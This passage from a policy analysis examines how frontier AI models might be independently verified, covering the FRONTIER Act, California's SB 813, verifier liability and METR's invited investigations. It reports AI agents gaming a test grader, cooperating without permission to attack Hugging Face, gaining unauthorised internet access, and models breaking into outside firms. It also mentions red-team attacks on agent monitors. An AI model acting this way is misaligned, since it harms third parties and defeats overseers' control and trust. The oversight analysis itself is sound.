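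A voluntary scheme is easier to enact, but the companies that most need checking can decline to join. The legal protection Ball proposes would persuade more of them to join. It would also make certification errors more serious, because people harmed by a wrongly certified model would have a weaker claim against its developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It is the most detailed attempt so far to turn the theory into law, and it keeps Hadfield and Clark's obligation to buy. A company's duties grow with its size:

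| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outsider for a yearly compliance audit |
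| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model and sold nothing would fall into neither tier, however dangerous the model was. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but never lower them. This is odd, because it directs them to consider efficiency improvements, which allow developers to build equally capable models with less computing power.

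A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise.

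A government that struggles to assess AI models may also struggle to assess verifiers' methods, though it would need fewer people to review a few verifiers than to review every model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He has introduced a rival bill under which the National Security Agency would examine powerful models before release. Clearances matter most for tests on weapons, because some of the knowledge a tester needs is secret. The FRONTIER Act allows verifiers to subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but that helps with these tests only if the specialists have clearances.

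#### The outcome that verifiers would check

Every assessment tests whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident involving weapons, uncontrolled harmful conduct or a model evading control causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

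Requiring a model's expected benefits to exceed its expected losses constrains verifiers less in practice than in theory. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an accident that kills a million people. At $13 million a life, close to the figure the US Transportation Department uses, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $130 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

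The test also permits more risk as models become more useful. Some people will find that sensible, since society tolerates road deaths for the sake of driving. But the people exposed to a catastrophe may not be the ones who benefit, and it is strange for a private verifier to decide how much risk the first group should bear for the second. Hadfield and Clark's scheme leaves that decision to government. The Under Secretary could give government more of that decision by writing numerical limits into the rules.

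#### The assessment cycle

The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a timetable with these deadlines:

- **Day 0:** The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
- **Day 14:** The company tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
- **Day 21:** The verifier, which has seven days to reply, gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
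- **Day 30:** The company sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill requires a verifier to deliver its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't bargain over the official report before the government has it. But the bill doesn't forbid a verifier from showing the company a draft, so some of the bargaining might happen earlier.

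If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to file a supplementary report, and the company must respond within 21 days of receiving it. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident. Assessments must also cover models that a company uses internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

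The bill is weakest where a company disagrees with its verifier. It allows fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to respond to a report, but it does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a determined official might read that phrase as a power to order fixes. Without that power, a company could avoid the fine by replying on time that it intended to do nothing. The verifier would then record the response as inadequate, and that finding would eventually become public.

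The scheme would also start slowly. A very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first such licence came on the day the rules were due, the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028. If nobody qualified for a licence, developers would never have to hire a verifier.

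#### Emergency orders

A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both steps if the danger was too urgent.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing within ten days of receiving it. The Secretary would then have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and prison if the violation was wilful.

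These rules would improve on the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June. Under the bill, an order must describe the circumstances that create the danger and state what would end the restriction. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

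Officials could still get around the bill. A future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence and use export controls again, as Lutnick did in June. An order under the bill could also escape much scrutiny. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, well within the life of a provisional order. The Secretary would have to publish the reasons for lifting a provisional order early, but would not have to publish anything if it expired.

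#### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if he or she finds that the verifier submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, failed in its legal duties or fell behind the technology. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified lack acceptable safeguards, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the company failed to make.

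This defence rewards verifiers for putting bad news in writing. It might also reward them for recommending everything they can think of, so that any later failure appears somewhere on the list. A company given 300 recommendations would have trouble identifying the few that mattered.

A bad verifier may look exactly like a good one for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 5% chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has about a 60% chance. An Under Secretary who waited for a catastrophe before revoking a licence would act too late, and would sometimes revoke the careful verifier's licence instead.

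The bill offers a partial remedy by letting the Under Secretary order further assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If officials did this routinely and at random, a verifier would know that a rival might soon repeat its work. The effect would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department used this power.

The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if few other verifiers were available. In 2005 US prosecutors made a deal with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because they feared reducing the four big auditors to three. The market for AI verifiers would be smaller than the market for auditors, because probably fewer than ten companies would count as very large developers. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers,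 their capacity and their independence.

### Should people be able to sue the verifiers?

The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers nearly complete protection from lawsuits. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO that assessed it for the resulting losses, provided the IVO held a licence at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

That exception is narrow. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. A plaintiff must show that the verifier acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that made harm very likely to outweigh any benefit. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that followed the bill's rules and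 the Under Secretary's guidance cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct.

The exception does not cover property damage. If a verifier knowingly approved an unsafe model that then destroyed $10 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the verifier. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in their reports, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. Apart from penalties under general laws against lying to the government, a dishonest verifier mainly risks losing its licence.

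Supporters of immunity can point out that specialist evaluators are small and the potential losses enormous. A single verdict would destroy an organisation like METR, and after a disaster every warning sign in its notes would look obvious to a jury. Without protection, the best evaluators might not apply for licences, leaving the work to large firms with more expertise in litigation than in AI. Victims could still sue the developer, which made the decisions and has far more money.

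Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, provide some evidence for this. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had shielded them from some lawsuits when companies quoted their ratings in documents for selling securities. The agencies refused to let companies quote the ratings, and part of the market for asset-backed securities froze. Within days, the Securities and Exchange Commission waived its requirement to include the ratings.

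Greater legal exposure does not seem to have made the rating agencies more accurate either. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the law and issued more false warnings. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. An AI verifier afraid of lawsuits might likewise object to everything, and companies and officials might learn to ignore it.

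The case against immunity is that the threat of lawsuits gives verifiers a reason to be careful when their clients would prefer that they weren't. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but shareholders can sue them. Lawsuits can also help expose dangers that officials might overlook, because injured people can demand internal documents without waiting for a regulator to investigate. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would choose the verifiers, supervise them and decide whether they had failed, so officials would have little incentive to disclose that they had licensed a bad one.

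Small evaluators seem to need some protection from liability to enter the market, but the bill gives too much. Congress could allow claims for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and cap damages at an amount verifiers could insure against. Germany already caps what statutory auditors owe for ordinary negligence. Capped damages would fall far short of compensating the victims of a catastrophe, but they would make carelessness expensive for verifiers, which is the more useful purpose of their liability.

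### Federal law against state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

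Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a more limited ban in the June draft that preceded the bill. The July version has no expiry date. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lawyers call this "floor" pre-emption. By the end of November the sponsors had not published the new text, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective.

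The choice between one national standard and separate state rules depends partly on how well anyone understands AI oversight. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, favours a national standard and argues that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a weak argument against rules for companies that have spent billions on AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said on the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. No government has yet run a working system of AI verification, so there is a good case for letting several try.

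The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer but none had come before the full House. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their control probably makes the floor more likely to pass and the original ban less likely.

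### California's voluntary version

California already has a much milder law on IVOs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the system as voluntary. Some essays that say SB 813 failed are describing an earlier version. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, that version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and might have protected certified developers from liability.

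The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether applicants have the technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that Newsom ordered the agency on 18 September to move faster.

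No AI company has to hire an independent verification organisation. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that it underwent an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies some reason to hire a verifier, since a favourable audit might help persuade a jury that they were careful. A cautious lawyer might still advise against it, because an audit that found problems could help the plaintiff. California was probably right to drop the liability shield, because courts have no way yet to tell which verifiers deserve that much trust.

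The legislature also removed a provision more central to the theory. The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to publish two levels of safety standard, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. According to *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels, so the state will decide who is a competent verifier without having to decide how safe a model should be. Verifiers may therefore end up setting the outcomes as well as the methods.

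Other states are moving cautiously too. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, that includes a pilot programme for independent verification, and Virginia has chosen to study the idea. TechNet, a trade group, warned California's legislators that such schemes, together with a proposal in Ohio, could produce conflicting ideas of best practice. A pilot is useful only if it can show that a scheme doesn't work. Connecticut would learn more if it had two verifiers assess the same system without seeing each other's work and then published how far they agreed.

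On 18 November a panel convened by Newsom recommended a much stronger system for California. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News. It would license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or lacked expertise, CalMatters reported. The panel also wanted the state to be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

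These recommendations restore a standard set by government and an obligation to undergo verification, both of which SB 813 left out. That is not surprising, since Hadfield was one of the panel's four members. The recommendations are not law, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would block many of them. The panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. This may work against the other recommendations, because it gives companies a reason to buy the smallest audit the law allows. The state could raise the same money from the companies' spending on computing power.

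The panel also asked California to consider having officials assign verifiers to companies. This would depart from Hadfield and Clark's original design, in which companies choose their regulator and competition for their business drives improvement.

### Does competition make verifiers better?

Credit ratings offer one of the best tests of that premise. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business for decades, and most borrowers paid for their own ratings. Fitch, a distant third, grew quickly after a series of mergers that began in the late 1990s. Its growth provided the competition that politicians had long called for.

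Fitch's market share grew more in some industries than in others. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave in industries and years where Fitch had a larger share with those where it had a smaller one, controlling for differences in borrowers' finances. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger. Since this might have meant that borrowers had become safer, Becker and Milbourn also checked how informative the ratings were. The ratings became less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

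The likely explanation is that a borrower with three agencies to choose from can put more pressure on each. But Fitch did not gain its customers at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries that might affect both. This casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, though it does not show that competition improved them.

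A.M. Best was almost the only firm rating American insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P required insurers to be stronger to earn a comparable grade. The better insurers within each A.M. Best grade chose to get a second rating from S&P, presumably to distinguish themselves from weaker companies with the same grade. Competition can therefore raise standards when strong companies want a demanding examiner and their customers notice the difference.

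A developer with unusually good safeguards might want a strict verifier. But most people who use a chatbot will never read an assessment of it, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Business customers and insurers are more likely to care how strict the verifier is. If they don't, a developer that must hire a verifier by law has a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one the government will accept.

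Vehicle inspection is a closer match for the FRONTIER Act, because government sets the limits and authorises private garages to check that cars meet them. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The risk of losing their authorisation did not stop garages from being lenient.

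None of these markets is quite like AI verification. Before a 2006 law, the SEC gave rating agencies an official designation but had little power to supervise them, so Becker and Milbourn mostly studied competition without the threat of revocation. The Under Secretary would have much more power, and a handful of six-monthly reports is easier to monitor than millions of car tests. But companies default every year, which shows investors how good the ratings were, while AI verifiers may go decades without such a test. Each verifier would also have very few possible clients, so losing one could cost it a large part of its income.

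Competition on price and method could still be useful if developers did not choose their own verifiers. Officials could assign verifiers to developers, have a second verifier repeat some assessments, and give more work to the verifiers that found the most real faults. Verifiers would then have a commercial reason to look harder. The government would need enough expertise to tell a real fault from a trivial one, but judging a documented fault is much easier than finding it.

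## Evaluators invited in by the companies

Evaluators invited by a company can start within days, whereas a verifier's first report under the FRONTIER Act might not appear until the end of 2028. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR, whose researchers began work at the company that evening.

Supporters of voluntary review cite its speed, and they also argue that the people who know how to test frontier models already work for evaluators, that companies may show more to people they trust than a law would require, and that testing methods may be too immature to write into law.

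### The case for an invitation

The argument that assessment methods are immature comes largely from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the forum's members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that different assessors' results were hard to compare because there were no technical standards for testing dangerous abilities.

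The forum therefore wants each developer to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look. If a model is far from any danger threshold, an outsider might only check the developer's own work, by rerunning some of the tests or looking for gaps in the reasoning. If the model is close to a threshold, the outsider might also design new tests or try to break the safeguards.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this flexibility is attractive. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if its cheating counted as failure and 71 hours if the cheating was left out. If a law had banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the choice between these methods would have decided whether the model could be released. Legislators could not have foreseen this.

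But this is only an argument against writing particular tests into law. A law could give evaluators a right to see evidence and publish findings, which would still apply after the tests became outdated. The FRONTIER Act already leaves the choice of methods to the verifiers.

The argument from trust has better evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing. That conclusion was probably unwelcome to the companies, which had given METR access voluntarily.

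Companies have also let evaluators attack their defences. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR staff member tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company facing a legal demand may instead ask its lawyers how little it has to hand over.

A company may keep working with an evaluator that has criticized it. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR reviewed two parts of the company's next risk report in October and November. This is only one company's response, and the criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate because METR had agreed with the conclusion in the end.

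Access based on trust works best when the company is trustworthy. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) saw an unredacted internal critique by one of the company's teams. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions underlying its assessment but could not publish the answers. METR's staff acknowledged that their practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

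The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect intellectual property such as training data. If companies follow this advice, trust may not get evaluators much more access than a well-written law would.

The companies don't defend voluntary review as a permanent arrangement. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has written that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported California's new laws on verifiers. That support commits them to little while the laws don't yet require anyone to hire a verifier, but it means the main dispute is about what should happen before a mandatory system exists and how long that period should last.

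### The pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models, and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea. Late that month President Trump presented technology executives with a one-page accord at a White House lunch. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

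Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means a company can sign it and do nothing without breaking any law. CNBC (2026) reported in October that the pledges did not specify who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

Under Anthropic's first contract, the company pays Accenture directly for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic justified the direct payment by citing the urgency of the work, and said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits, which planned to try out parts of the arrangement with their own money.

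The other terms are less clear. Anthropic said that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to an opinion piece in Financial Express, Amodei wants evaluators to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. That is welcome, but it would protect Accenture's staff much better if it were in their contract. CNBC's account of the deal gives no price, duration or conditions for ending it.

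OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts, and in November it agreed to let METR and Apollo Research into its laboratories. The two evaluators differ on payment. METR is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It also refuses donations from staff of frontier developers. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as they are in more established industries.

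Under the known terms of its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before it can publish what employees tell it. This is more restrictive than the word "embedded" might suggest. An embedded evaluator's main advantage over a visitor is probably that staff will mention things nobody thought to write down, and those are the hardest to prove independently.

Any of these arrangements can end without public notice. A pledge gives an evaluator no right to stay, and although a contract may give one while it lasts, the company decides whether to renew it. Companies could make these arrangements harder to end by promising in advance to announce when one ends and to let the departing evaluator publish its own account of why it left.

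### METR's investigation as a test case

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer is the best-documented example of what invited evaluators can achieve. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked for the investigation. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. They took no fee.

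OpenAI had some influence over the questions. Six of the seven resembled questions that METR had proposed in public the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI added the last, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, but it also suited OpenAI, which would be less embarrassed by a flaw in the test than by one in its model. METR found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

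#### What the investigators saw

METR read, or used AI to read, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not have got through the material in six days if OpenAI had not raised their limit on text processing speed tenfold.

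The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR that OpenAI's researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not change the conditions to see whether the model behaved differently. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check its claims.

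The most instructive part of the investigation is how METR came to see as much as it did:

- **3 August:** METR asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, because it said that collecting the data would take much longer.
- **7 August:** METR submitted a draft stating that its transcripts probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity related to the attack.
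- **12 August:** OpenAI repeated METR's analysis with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It invited the investigators back to look at a fuller set.
- **15–16 August:** METR worked with the new set, which covered nearly all the relevant agents.

OpenAI may have needed the time to gather the records, but METR also had some leverage. OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR could publicly describe the scope and terms of the work, so if METR had based its report on 30% of the evidence, it would probably have had to say so. An invited evaluator has no legal power to demand documents, and the right to say publicly what it was refused may be the best substitute.

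#### What they concluded and what OpenAI changed

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had cooperated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was graded, rather than to steal the answers.

METR's account differed from the usual one in the press and, in emphasis, from OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), which appeared on the same day, called attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, though it also described the agents' interest in the grader. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that wanted to know how the grader worked. Without METR's report, outsiders would have had only the company's interpretation.

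OpenAI said it was building more isolated environments for running models and restricting their access to the internet. It made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in testing or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August.

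METR does not deserve credit for all of these changes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But most of the changes concern security, monitoring and incident handling, and the agreement had kept METR from assessing OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents, and that the company did not respond when asked about them.

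In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The terms agreed in July had excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so this is good evidence that trust widens access. But OpenAI again decided when the examination would happen.

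### Who has the last word

Editorial control is the final say over what an evaluator's published report contains. Both Amodei and OpenAI have said that evaluators should be editorially independent, so the remaining dispute is over what counts as control.

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each of the four companies a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The OpenAI investigation had similar terms.

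Readers can partly see how OpenAI used its right to redact non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. Separately, it commented on the drafts, and METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

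Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed the company for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for outside scrutiny. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back, or said the report was much better than having only the company's version.

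The critic is right about OpenAI's formal power. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to remove non-public information is close to a right to remove anything. OpenAI could have deleted the facts readers would need to be convinced of a conclusion, though it could not make METR state one it did not hold. The report is credible because METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is much better than having to trust OpenAI.

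The Financial Express piece proposes a sensible way to let a company correct an evaluation without controlling what is published. The company could challenge errors, supply more evidence and identify information that would create a security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise could then decide what to withhold. The public would still get the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and a note of any material disagreement.

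This would work well for instructions on how to break a safeguard, but it would not settle disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the stated reason for limiting quotations was commercial. A security expert has no special skill at judging whether a trade secret's value outweighs the public's interest in the evidence. It might help to let the company withhold a trade secret but always allow the evaluator to state in general terms what it was and which conclusion it affected.

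### What evaluators are asking for

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluation. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the letter urges companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also suggests that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

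METR's investigation met some of these requests better than others. METR disclosed its conflicts of interest unusually well, including the free credits and its worry about discouraging future invitations, but it did not have full editorial control. Two organisations took part, but they worked as one team and wrote one report, so nobody could compare independent conclusions. The investigators' access to the deactivated model was no worse than that of OpenAI's researchers, but they had to ask for records they could not retrieve themselves.

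The request for equal access is the most ambitious, and it conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to share the minimum. Companies have a real security argument against it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that let them use public AI models, and that attackers later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But if five outside groups had the same access as a laboratory's safety staff, a thief would have five more organisations to try, most with smaller security budgets than the laboratory.

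That is more a reason to have evaluators work on the company's premises and machines, as METR did at OpenAI, than to show them less. Technology can also protect the evaluator's secrets from the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test questions, so it cannot train a model to pass them. Voluntary arrangements are a good place to try such methods before a law depends on them.

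### A small sector with a lot of new money

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but METR is clearly much richer than before. Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round.

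There are still very few evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted five embedded evaluators from METR, METR would have to send 30 people, more than half its staff, leaving few to develop new tests or investigate the next incident. Accenture can supply people much faster, but it can't quickly supply people who have spent years studying how AI agents misbehave.

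Kevin Werbach, who heads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the sector is not yet robust enough. Money will help, but new evaluators also need experience with frontier models, and they can get most of that experience only inside the companies. Embedding evaluators there could ease this shortage by training people who don't work for a developer, but it could also make developers want to hire them.

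### Problems nobody has been invited to look at

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield object that voluntary review depends on voluntary disclosure. They point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents because the companies chose to reveal them. The point holds even though both writers have promoted licensed verification for years and Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act.

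The second example is more troubling than the Hugging Face case. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test to the internet. Nobody had detected the intrusions at the time, and even an honest company can't invite an evaluator to investigate something it doesn't know about.

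Embedded evaluators could do more than visiting ones. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel and gaining internet access it should not have had, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious the May incident was. An outside evaluator with continuing access might have heard about the incident and pressed the matter, but would have needed permission to ask about things outside an agreed list of questions, and OpenAI staff who felt free to talk. That openness is harder to assume since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that two of them linked to their contacts with evaluators.

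## The case against relying on audits

Business groups object that compulsory AI audits would arrive before anyone has agreed how to conduct them, and they want companies to keep assessing themselves for now. Other critics think that even mature audits would reassure the public without making AI much safer. Some would rather make developers pay more when their systems do harm.

### Is it too early to require audits?

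Industry groups argued for waiting in 2025, when they opposed AB 1405, a California bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for any audits that other state laws might require, but it did not require audits itself. Auditors would have to pay a fee, describe their procedures, have no financial interest in a client beyond payment for the audit, and wait a year before taking a job with that client.

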